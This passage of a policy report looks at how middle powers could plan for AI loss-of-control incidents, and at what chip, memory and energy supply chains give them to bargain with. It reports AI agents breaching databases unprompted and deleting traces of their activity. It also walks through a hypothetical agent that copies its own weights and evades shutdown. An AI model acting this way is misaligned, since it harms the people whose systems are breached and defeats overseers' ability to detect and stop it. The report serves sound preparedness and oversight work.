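Sceptics also doubt that a middle power could do anything useful about loss of control. They argue that the fault would arise in training, which the country's officials can neither direct nor inspect. An emergency plan in The Hague or Singapore would make no difference if the system were so capable that nobody could stop it. If people could stop it, the developer would probably do so first, since it knows the model and controls most of the computers the model runs on.

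Hostile users are already using AI. In November 2026, attackers struck Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. North Korean hackers and Russian influence campaigns also need attention now. If a small security service assigns an analyst to loss of control over AI, it has one fewer to work on these threats.

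Security agencies exist to find hostile actors. They recruit informants, intercept messages, work out who was responsible for a hostile act and try to deter that person or state. None of this works well against software that no person or state is directing. Widening the agencies' mandate also carries a risk, because a service that may investigate any technology that could malfunction has a reason to look into many ordinary companies. And if officials raise the alarm over every malfunction, the public may stop listening. Stix and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for loss of control, also warn against "crying wolf".

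### Reasons to plan for it

States already prepare for dangers that they cannot prevent and nobody intends, such as floods and pandemics. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the American government, includes loss of control among its three scenarios. It draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning because officials in those fields also have to prepare without knowing what will happen or when.

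The harm can also cross borders. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a health-system database in Australia. Australia had no part in building the agent, and its public learned of the breach about three months later.

A middle power without a frontier lab can still do something about loss of control. Stix and colleagues concentrate on three things that whoever installs a model can control: where it is used, what tools it has, and what it may do without human approval. They set aside the model's abilities and tendencies, which nobody understands well. A government can regulate all three in its own power stations and ministries. For example, it can keep an American model away from the controls of a dam, even though it can't make the model follow instructions more reliably.

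The argument that a plan would be either useless or unnecessary also leaves out many cases in between. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents where recovery is impossible from those where it is extremely costly. Plans matter when recovery is possible but costly, and Gruetzemacher argues that stronger defences can make recovery possible in some incidents where it otherwise would not be. A government also can't count on the developer to notice an incident first. According to Fang, OpenAI learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face because OpenAI's own agents had deleted the traces of their activity.

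The most practical argument concerns legal responsibility. Nicolaï, the Dutch senator who questioned the government in September, asked which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate, restrict and immediately stop a dangerous AI system that no hostile person directs, and which legal provisions let them do so. If no body has all four powers, officials will discover this during an emergency. Even in Britain, the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to a 2025 finding by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, quoted in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

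This argument holds even if loss of control is unlikely, because naming a responsible authority takes little effort. A cybersecurity agency or a civil-protection service might do the job better than an intelligence agency, whose officers could help rule out a human attacker. But agencies that hunt spies can also take an interest in the subject. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warning about "non-human, autonomous AI systems" that people might one day be unable to supervise or stop.

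### How likely it is

The latest International AI Safety Report records sharp disagreement among experts without resolving it. Its narrow definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher adopts, requires that nobody controls the systems any longer and that regaining control would be impossible or "extremely costly". The July incidents don't meet that definition, but they would meet the one in a 2025 bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. That definition, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. People who agree on the facts about July can therefore still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

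Forecasts vary just as much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates implied an even chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect this within a decade. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could threaten human survival within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Fang, however, lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who consider the danger exaggerated.

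These forecasts cover different things. The survey was about when AI will become very capable, and very capable AI might still obey people. Hubinger's estimate is about the worst possible outcome, while a security planner also needs to know the chance of an incident that costs a billion euros and is over in a week. Nobody in the debate has a reliable figure for that chance. Commercial interests could also influence opinions on both sides, because Nvidia sells AI chips and Anthropic benefits if customers see it as the careful developer.

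There is better evidence on how fast things are changing. On 29 November, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute described in a letter to Burnham how much AI now helps to build its successors. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) gives some of the figures:

- An OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work for each day of his or her own, up from half a day at the start of the year.
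- AI leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February.
- The testing organisation METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

These figures measure automation, and a fast-moving laboratory can still be in control of its models. But they weaken the case for treating loss of control as a distant danger, because several generations of models could appear between updates to a strategy that a government revises every four years. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors also wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. They had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

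The July incidents add more direct evidence that agents can attack strangers unprompted and that the developer may be slow to find out. But no agent kept running without its developer's computers. The testers had also removed safeguards, so the number of incidents per test doesn't show how often accidents would happen in everyday use.

A government can still decide whether to prepare without an agreed probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that legal powers, a contact channel and regular exercises cost €10 million a year and would prevent €1 billion of damage in a serious incident. The money would be well spent if the chance of such an incident were at least 1 per cent a year. A government could therefore reject Hubinger's estimate and still have reason to prepare, though the same calculation would not justify diverting most of a cyber-defence budget.

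### Britain and China as comparisons

Burnham's statement of 30 November went further than the strategies of the Netherlands, Canada, South Korea and the Gulf states. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could build themselves without human control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wanted every nation to accept that people must always keep control over AI. Earlier that month, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of China's Communist Party, had warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

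| Government or publication | Position on AI outside human control | Accompanying action |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Very small chance of affecting national security for now (2024) | Prime minister supports a safety institute |
| Canada | "Frontier AI" listed as a challenge, without naming the danger | Detailed security policies still to come |
| Singapore | "A very real risk" (foreign minister, 2026) | Research exchange, proposed UN convention |
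| South Korea | Part of the safety institute's remit, but not the main reason for national models | Safety research |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems of control | Nominated experts to an international panel |
| Britain | Humans must always retain control | New Cabinet committee, more money for testing and cyber defence |
| *Qiushi* | Possible threat to human survival | No call to slow development |

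Singapore's foreign minister used language close to Burnham's two months earlier, but in New York rather than in a domestic security document. The two governments differ more in what they do at home. Burnham will chair the new committee himself. In February, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) had already confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament, that the technology ministry's register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios.

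Still, much of what Britain is paying for would be familiar to the Dutch or Singaporean governments. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A planned law would cover data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Most of this would help against both hackers and runaway AI agents, provided the reporting duty also covers intrusions with no human attacker.

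Britain is an imperfect model for middle powers without frontier AI labs because Google DeepMind is based in London, and Burnham was able to question the heads of Anthropic and DeepMind within two days of making his statement. China also has its own developers and can give them orders.

The *Qiushi* essay is also harder to interpret than a prime minister's speech. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. But some readers might see the essay as the journal's opinion and not a change in policy. China's emergency planning gives firmer evidence of official concern. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the national plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks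 and epidemics. The phrase could include misuse, but the list shows that a government can put AI among the hazards it monitors without first identifying an enemy.

### Preparation without a laboratory

Detecting loss of control is the hardest part for a state that trains no models. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A middle power could look for the effects instead, by requiring operators of essential services to report unexplained behaviour by AI agents, and data-centre owners to report unknown customers who suddenly use large amounts of computing power. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory incident reporting.

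Next, someone must have the power to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an AI incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher offers a scheme with three classes, which a government could adapt to decide who may order what:

| Class | Typical measure | Who might authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate a system or, at most, one data centre | The operator, without asking the government |
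| 1 | Disconnect parts of the network or shut down groups of data centres | A minister named in advance |
| 2 | Shut down power or other critical infrastructure | The head of government |

The third column follows his principle that more disruptive steps need higher-level approval. He thinks a Class 2 shutdown could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care, so he would reserve it for the most extreme threat. For almost every government, useful planning concerns the first two classes.

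Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses for different causes. When automated systems interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit-breakers that disconnect them automatically and are easy to reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system is working against its operators, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, each kept in place until investigators confirm that the threat has gone, because reconnecting early could restart the incident. Circuit-breakers are cheap and have well-tested equivalents in power grids and nuclear plants, so a middle power could sensibly begin with them.

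The plan also needs a list of the country's large data centres and the essential services that depend on each. Otherwise an official could order a shutdown without knowing that it will disable a hospital. Backup sites limit the harm from a shutdown, and ministers who know this will hesitate less to order one.

Officials then need a way to reach developers abroad at any hour and an agreement on what the developers will disclose. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's help, which could be quicker than making their own arrangements. But AJ Bell cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model even from that institute, so Britain might not always have the information they need either.

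Exercises would test all this. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series in which participants act as senior US security officials facing an AI crisis. A middle power running its own version should change the premise, since its ministers could not summon the developer to a meeting. Canada's 2025 workshop explored what the world might look like in 2030, but its officials would learn different things by practising their response to a single night of crisis.

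### An escaped agent, hour by hour

In this hypothetical case, it is 02:00 on Saturday in a European middle power and 17:00 on Friday in California. Monitoring software at a water company detects an engineer's account copying files from the control room. The night staff lock the account, which they can do without outside help.

By 03:00, the national cyber centre has found the same activity at a university and a freight company. All of it comes from servers in a commercial data centre, rented with stolen card details. The intruder tries dozens of methods at once, which suggests AI, but an AI agent acting on its own would look the same as one used by a criminal. The duty officer suspects a particular American model. Only its developer's records, which are in California, can show whether a customer is directing it.

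At 04:00, the duty officer calls the developer. If there is a prior agreement, an engineer answers and begins to search; otherwise, the officer may reach a customer-support queue just as the offices are closing for the weekend. Information has to flow both ways because the developer may not know that anything is wrong, so the officer sends the times and network addresses of the intrusions.

The data centre's owner disconnects the rented servers at 05:00, a Class 0 measure that the owner's contract with the customer already allows. For the next hour, the incident seems to be over.

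At 06:00, the activity resumes from two other data centres, one across the border. The response now depends on where the model is running. If the agents are sending their requests to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can stop them all by refusing the requests. If they have copied the model's parameters to rented machines, the developer can no longer switch it off.

The network operator might find traces of such a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could carry in under 14 minutes, so the copying was probably over before anyone looked. The developer may be able to tell from its own records whether the parameters left its systems, but the cyber centre has no way to check.

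By 07:30, somebody must decide whether to act before the developer replies. The remaining domestic data centre also hosts pharmacy records and a payment service. The interior minister, who is responsible for Class 1 measures by law, disconnects two of its halls from the internet but leaves the power on to preserve evidence. Pharmacies switch to a backup. If no law had named a minister, the police might have waited until they had a suspect, and the intelligence service until it could identify a foreign state.

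The developer calls back at 11:00 to say that the agents came from an internal test and that one copy of the parameters is missing. The developer blocks every request from the agents and sends digital fingerprints of the stolen files, along with a list of compromised passwords. The minister orders the power cut in both halls. The neighbouring country has to cut power simultaneously, or the agents could restart from there.

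Investigators spend the afternoon searching for hidden copies. They can search only for what the developer has described, and they may miss a copy that the agents have altered or split into pieces. At midnight, the data centre restarts one hall, still disconnected from the internet, while investigators watch for unusual activity. By 02:00 on Sunday, pharmacies and payments are working normally, but nobody can yet be certain the incident is over.

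The government could detect the intrusion and disconnect the servers using only domestic information. But if the developer had said nothing, ministers would have had to assume that a copy of the AI was loose and keep many more machines switched off for longer. Good contacts abroad therefore reduce the damage from a country's own shutdowns, even if they don't prevent the escape.

### What would settle the dispute

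Part of the disagreement is about whether existing cyber plans are good enough. A government could test this within months by running two exercises with the same technical events, one with a human attacker and one without. If the same officials responded equally fast in both, using the same legal powers, a separate plan for loss of control would add little. If the second exercise stalled because nobody had authority or the developer didn't answer, existing plans would have a gap regardless of how likely an incident is.

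Estimating how likely loss of control is requires evidence from developers. The case for planning would be much stronger if independent testers saw models repeatedly evade a serious attempt to shut them down, or keep themselves running on computers outside the developer's control. A record of incidents in ordinary use would also help if it included the number of agents running, the safeguards in place, and whether the developer or the victim noticed first. It could show whether escapes become rarer or more common as agents become more capable.

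Sceptics would have a much stronger case if control methods kept working on each new generation of models, in tests that the models could not recognise as tests. The British institute's directors found no reliable evidence of that in November. Middle powers can't produce most of this evidence themselves, because foreign companies own the models and the records, but they can write down now which findings would make them change their plans.

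## What a place in the AI supply chain can buy

American companies own the leading models and most of the evidence about the models' safety, but they cannot build the models alone. Their chips depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, and some of the companies want Gulf electricity and money. A state that supplies something scarce could ask in return for guaranteed access to the models, or for a say in how safely developers train them. The United Arab Emirates has won easier access to chips this way. A say in safety is harder to win, because a threat to withhold supplies works slowly, invites retaliation and usually reaches developers only through several other companies.

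### The chokepoints and who holds them

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest parts of each circuit with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light. Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough so that it doesn't have to wait. Two Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest.

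| Input | Main holder | Share | What a halt would stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands (ASML) | All sales | Growth in the output of advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK hynix, Samsung) | About four-fifths of sales in 2025 | Production of new AI processors |
| Energy and sites | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Small so far, with 200 megawatts complete at the Abu Dhabi campus | Processors in those buildings |
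| Capital | Gulf state funds | Small beside American companies' own spending | Future funding rounds |
| Transit and invoicing | Singapore | 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the year to January 2025, but under 2 per cent by delivery | Some resales to third countries |

Only EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory are clearly chokepoints. Gulf energy and money are useful, but developers can find both elsewhere. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX hopes to build up more than $100 billion in AI assets, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone.

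Many of the Nvidia customers behind Singapore's 18 per cent pay through offices there but have the chips delivered elsewhere. Singapore's government cannot stop an American developer from buying an American company's chips, but it can help Washington catch people who divert chips to China. In 2025, for example, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines.

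Such policing may earn trust instead. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that if the superpowers restricted access to their best models, a partner would need to be both damaging to cut off and able to prevent leaks. Singapore is better placed to meet the second condition.

The Dutch and Korean governments do not own their countries' chokepoints. They can refuse export licences, but private companies would lose the sales.

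### From a threat to a shortage

If South Korea stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory to American chip companies until Washington guaranteed it access to frontier models, nothing would change in the data centres that day. Installed processors would keep running for years, and chip companies would work through their stocks of memory. If Seoul had announced a deadline, the companies would have bought extra beforehand.

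Micron would then expand as fast as it could build factories, and some buyers would accept slower memory. Developers could also move processors from serving customers to training new models. Foreign customers might be the first to lose service, so the halt could cause the loss of access that Seoul wanted to prevent.

A middle power that withheld supplies would probably face retaliation before the shortage took effect. Brookings expects that even a cooperative effort by middle powers to pool their AI capacity could provoke Washington. It could attach licence conditions to advanced processors, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, restrict semiconductor imports or use its security relationships as pressure. South Korea would be exposed to this pressure because its own frontier project needs 10,000 Nvidia processors, chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and some 28,500 American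 troops help to defend it against North Korea.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but the Netherlands has similar weaknesses. ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego, and American export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. The United States could therefore interrupt production of any machines that the Dutch government threatened to withhold.

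### How long a halt would take to slow training

In an invented example, a developer has 1 million processors and adds 100,000 a month. Korean companies supply 80 per cent of the memory. When Korean exports stop, stocks of memory last two months, and each finished processor takes another three months to reach a data centre and start work. The developer therefore keeps adding 100,000 processors a month for five months. After that, it can add only 20,000 a month.

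| Time since the halt | Processors planned | Processors installed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 12 months | 2.2 million | 1.64 million |
| 24 months, with no new supplier | 3.4 million | 1.88 million |

After a year, the developer has a quarter fewer processors than it planned, though 64 per cent more than when the halt began. The resulting delay to its models depends on how quickly training methods improve. If those methods did not improve, the developer would need another 28 months to reach 2.2 million processors.

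But Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also puts many tests on a single scale, found a rate somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. A sixfold gain over a year is about 16 per cent a month. Two months of such gains would let 1.64 million processors do the work of 2.2 million, so the developer would be about two months late instead of 28.

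The real delay would lie between those figures, because researchers need processors to discover better methods. Epoch AI also found that some methods show their full value only in very large training runs. In the first year, the delay would probably be closer to two months, since the developer would still have more processors than before.

A halt in ASML's deliveries would take longer to matter. In this example, chip factories could keep making 100,000 processors a month with the machines they have, but they could not expand. The lost expansion might not affect data centres for a year, because it may take that long for a new machine's chips to be running in one. If ASML refused to maintain the existing machines, that would have an effect sooner.

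A Gulf host could act fastest, by cutting the power. But the finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold only about 64,000 processors, and this developer would replace that many in less than three weeks.

### Anthropic's figures on compute

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better methods had contributed more than additional computing power to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. If he is right, a government that withholds hardware is restricting the input that has recently mattered less.

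Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

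Methods may also start to improve faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects faster gains as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). If so, the developer in the example would make up for its missing processors even sooner.

Hardware still matters, however. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) feared that the figures undermined control through compute. Vladimir Nesov responded that Anthropic's strongest 2026 models may have taken more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that this year's new methods cut the requirement to a third. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10^26 operations, more than the Korean teams or Mistral appear to have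 used.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers evidence for both sides. Epoch AI notes that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million processor-hours on Nvidia chips weaker than the best. A developer with a million such chips could do that much computing in under three hours. But the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) reported that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training after runs on Huawei's chips failed. Better methods let DeepSeek use fewer chips, but at the time it still needed Nvidia's for training.

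Export controls can hold back a developer that is short of chips, but a middle power that wants something from an American developer is dealing with a customer that already has a very large number of them.

### What suppliers have obtained so far

In the Dutch case, most of the pressure has come from Washington. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it began to require licences for advanced deep ultraviolet machines, an older technology, and in 2024 it extended this to more models. The government cited its own national security, and it may well have shared the American concern about China's armed forces. But the restrictions limited who could make advanced chips and placed no conditions on how anyone trained AI.

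The pressure has continued with the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would make allies tighten their controls on China or face unilateral American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. It covers both the sale and servicing of deep ultraviolet machines. According to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a report in China's state-owned *Global Times* that cites Bloomberg and Reuters, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If the bill passes, the report says, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

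Sjoerdsma had already brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. He signed in Washington on 23 June, while the Dutch government was lobbying against export curbs on ASML (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The June export order was still in force that day. Washington lifted it a week later, but for every country, so joining gave Dutch users no visible advantage over users in countries that had not joined.

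South Korea's position in the supply chain may have helped its companies join Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws, which named Samsung and SK hynix among its Korean partners. This is weak evidence of bargaining power, because both companies also run software and networks that many others depend on, which could be why they were included.

The UAE has the best record of benefiting from its place in the AI supply chain. Its energy, investment and wartime help came before the July 2026 rule that lets its government import advanced chips without a licence. But the rule does not promise access to any American model, and an order like the one in June would still apply to Emirati citizens.

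China has shown that control of a chokepoint can change American policy. In October 2025, it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, Washington agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese-owned companies, and Beijing suspended its new controls. But China dominates the refining of these metals, has its own large market and does not rely on American troops. The Netherlands and South Korea would have far less leverage if they threatened Washington.

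These bargains were about trade, chips and security. The American government did obtain a safety measure by stopping foreign sales of Fable 5, after which Anthropic trained a new filter against the jailbreak that had worried officials. The government could stop the sales because it had legal power over Anthropic. The filter addressed misuse but did not make the model any more likely to accept correction.

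### Why a safety condition is harder to win

One obstacle is that ASML is several steps removed from AI developers. It sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to developers. If the Dutch government wanted developers to let independent experts test their models, each company in that chain would have to impose the condition on its customers. TSMC and Nvidia have little reason to do so, and Dutch officials could not see whether developers had complied.

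A country that hosts a data centre deals directly with the developer or its cloud provider. It could use the lease to bar anyone from training or running a frontier model on the site until a testing body has examined the model. Officials could count the processors and measure electricity use, but they would need access to the model to learn how it behaves. The Gulf states are therefore better placed than the Netherlands to ask for a safety condition, even though a developer could replace their sites much more easily than ASML's machines.

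The wording would also be difficult, because a compute threshold can miss capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations had left the July attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers to 10^25.

A government also has to choose what to ask for. A minister who has one credible threat and fears losing access will probably use the threat to secure access. Asking for safety tests as well makes a deal harder to reach, and every country benefits from a safer model, including those that risked nothing. This helps explain why a state might care about loss of control and still use its bargaining power to secure access.

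### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a supplier can ask for also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describe four scenarios based on how fast AI progresses and how far the best models lead cheap ones, which they call the frontier premium.

The "Chokepoint World" scenario combines fast progress with a large gap. In this scenario, large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, developers prevent rivals from copying their models through distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. US security agencies push to limit who can use the best systems, while allies lobby for privileged access.

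The names of the other three scenarios suggest what would matter in each. In "Tiered Access", a large gap and slower progress would leave more time to negotiate levels of access. In "Transform or Die", fast progress and a small gap would favour countries that can reorganise their economies quickly. In "Adopt for Advantage", where progress is slow and the gap is small, countries could gain most by using widely available AI well, and guaranteed access to the best model would be worth less.

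Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider chokepoints valuable in nearly all of these futures, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers' standing. They therefore advise governments to seek such positions before knowing which future to expect, as Taiwan did when it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

This is good advice about access, but Anthropic's figures complicate it. Chokepoint World assumes that computing power drives the gains. If secret methods drove them instead, the gap could be just as large while ASML's machines and Korean memory mattered less. Supplier states would then have less to offer in exchange for access, even though they might need it just as much.

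### Leases, specialisation and pooled capacity

Leicht favours trade over threats. He proposes that middle powers build data centres quickly and rent them to American AI companies, on the condition that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale in the host country. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with the US government, because a company with billions of dollars at stake abroad would lobby for exemptions if the government tried to cut off the host countries' access.

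Such a promise would not have helped in June. Anthropic had to obey the order whatever its contracts said, and it disabled both models for Americans too, so it would not have broken a promise of equal treatment. A contract might have mattered more in September, when Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted American institutions. A contract could also make a company less willing to accept an informal request from the White House.

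The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the trade. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she objects that Europeans are being told to concede almost anything on energy and building permits in exchange for models whose importance others exaggerate. In an earlier reply to Leicht, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she argued that tying European industry to American labs would deepen its dependence. Europe already has the factory data and industrial skills, and in her view it would be handing them to the stronger partner.

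Which of them is right depends partly on who pays for the data centre. An American company that has spent billions on a data centre abroad cannot move it, so the host's bargaining power grows once construction ends. If the host has paid, the tenant can leave the host with an empty building. Canada may therefore have more bargaining power over the data centre that Meta is financing in Alberta than Abu Dhabi has over the campus that its own company is building.

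Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI well in their governments and economies. Success would bring them much of the economic benefit without a national model. But a country that has rebuilt its hospitals and factories around American models has more to lose the next time access is cut off.

Chatham House offers a wider choice. Each of the four approaches in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* involves a different bargain:

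- Specialise, and exchange a scarce capability for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. The government should be able to block foreign takeovers. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 a major strategic loss for Britain.
- Align with the United States or China, but put in writing when the partner may suspend the arrangement, and keep enough expertise at home to leave.
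- Share infrastructure, research and purchasing with other countries, so that a superpower cannot easily isolate one of them.
- Hedge by using several suppliers, with money and replacement contracts ready in case one withdraws. Chatham House thinks this suits Singapore and Japan, which have the technical skill to run a mixture of systems.

Written terms would at least give a government something to cite instead of a vague hope of goodwill. They are less reliable when the other party can change its export rules at short notice.

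Brookings prefers that Japan, South Korea and Europe share large training runs, computing centres and testing, with each country keeping control over how it uses the results. They would concentrate on industrial AI for power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may value a trusted supplier above a cheap one. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Leicht estimates that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, and he doubts that it will be built.

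Pooling would not remove the dependence on American chips. Japan's Noetra, which Brookings considers the most promising example, has attracted 44 investors and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. To reduce the risk of this dependence, the partners could jointly stockpile processors and support chipmakers in Japan and South Korea.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to make threats. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026) wants Europe to stop sending ASML machines to the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced American models, and to talk to China if that fails. But most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a ban limited to the United States would not affect the main supply. Talks with China would also mean turning to a country that the Dutch intelligence services regard as a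 major threat.

Brookings argues that middle powers should keep lithography and memory out of such disputes. In its view, mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint, and framing it as a weapon would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. This seems the better approach for a country seeking access, since Washington already knows where its chips come from and an open threat would mainly encourage it to pay for substitutes. But a country that wants developers to change their safety testing as a condition of supply has to ask for it.

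### Open-weight models as a fallback

If open-weight models are good enough, governments may not need to bargain for access. Brookings points out that Chinese models near the frontier cost very little to obtain, although a state still needs processors to run them.

This argument is stronger because the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. At Epoch AI's rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now. That is close to the size of Mistral's latest run, and to what one team in South Korea's national competition could train with half a year of state-provided chips. Followers may need even less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability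 fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

A year-old capability is enough for translating documents or answering citizens' questions, but it may not be for cyber defence, where the defender's model has to find a flaw before the attacker's does. Even a lag of a few months would give an attacker with a better model plenty of time, and Kimi K3 was still behind at such tasks in July.

The supply of new open models could also shrink or stop. In 2025, Leicht estimated that leading open models were roughly half a year behind the frontier. By June 2026 his estimate was about four months, but he expects the gap to grow as developers restrict who can study and copy their best systems. He has also suggested that China might publish fewer models if criminals or terrorists did serious harm with them. Governments would keep the copies they already had, but those copies would soon be out of date.

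Open models therefore give governments a good reason not to accept every demand in exchange for access to frontier models, as Caffarra argues, but they cannot fully replace that access. They do not make frontier models safer. Their main value for safety may be indirect, because a government that could manage without the newest American model for a few months would be freer to ask for independent testing instead of guaranteed supply.

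### What would settle the matter

The next American restriction would test whether supplying scarce goods helps a country get access. If the Netherlands and South Korea got a model back weeks before allies that supply nothing scarce, and no security agreement explained the difference, their chokepoints would be much of the reason. If everyone regained access at once, as happened with Fable 5 in July, the case for investing heavily in such a position would be weaker.

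A single lease might be enough to improve safety. The host country could require independent testing before a developer trained or ran a model on its territory, and enforce the requirement even when it delayed a launch. If the developer complied, other hosts could copy the clause. If the developer moved to another country, other hosts would know that the clause can drive developers away, and they would have to insist on it together or give it up.

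The value of hardware is harder for outsiders to judge. Developers know how much their progress slows when chips run short, but they keep this secret. The testing organisation METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A similar inquiry could estimate how many months of progress a developer would lose if it received no new processors for a year, and publish the answer as a range. The threat of withholding memory chips or chipmaking machines would give Seoul and The Hague little to bargain with if the loss were a month or two, but far more if it were a year or longer.

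## Whether rules, testing and research reach the developers

A government that cannot credibly threaten to withhold memory chips or chipmaking machines can still write laws, test models and pay for safety research. Among the states compared here, only the Netherlands has a law that exposes frontier developers to large fines, through its membership of the European Union. British government testers have found faults that developers then fixed. There is little evidence so far that outside rules or tests have changed how companies train their models, and Leicht thinks safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to use them for this purpose.

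### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

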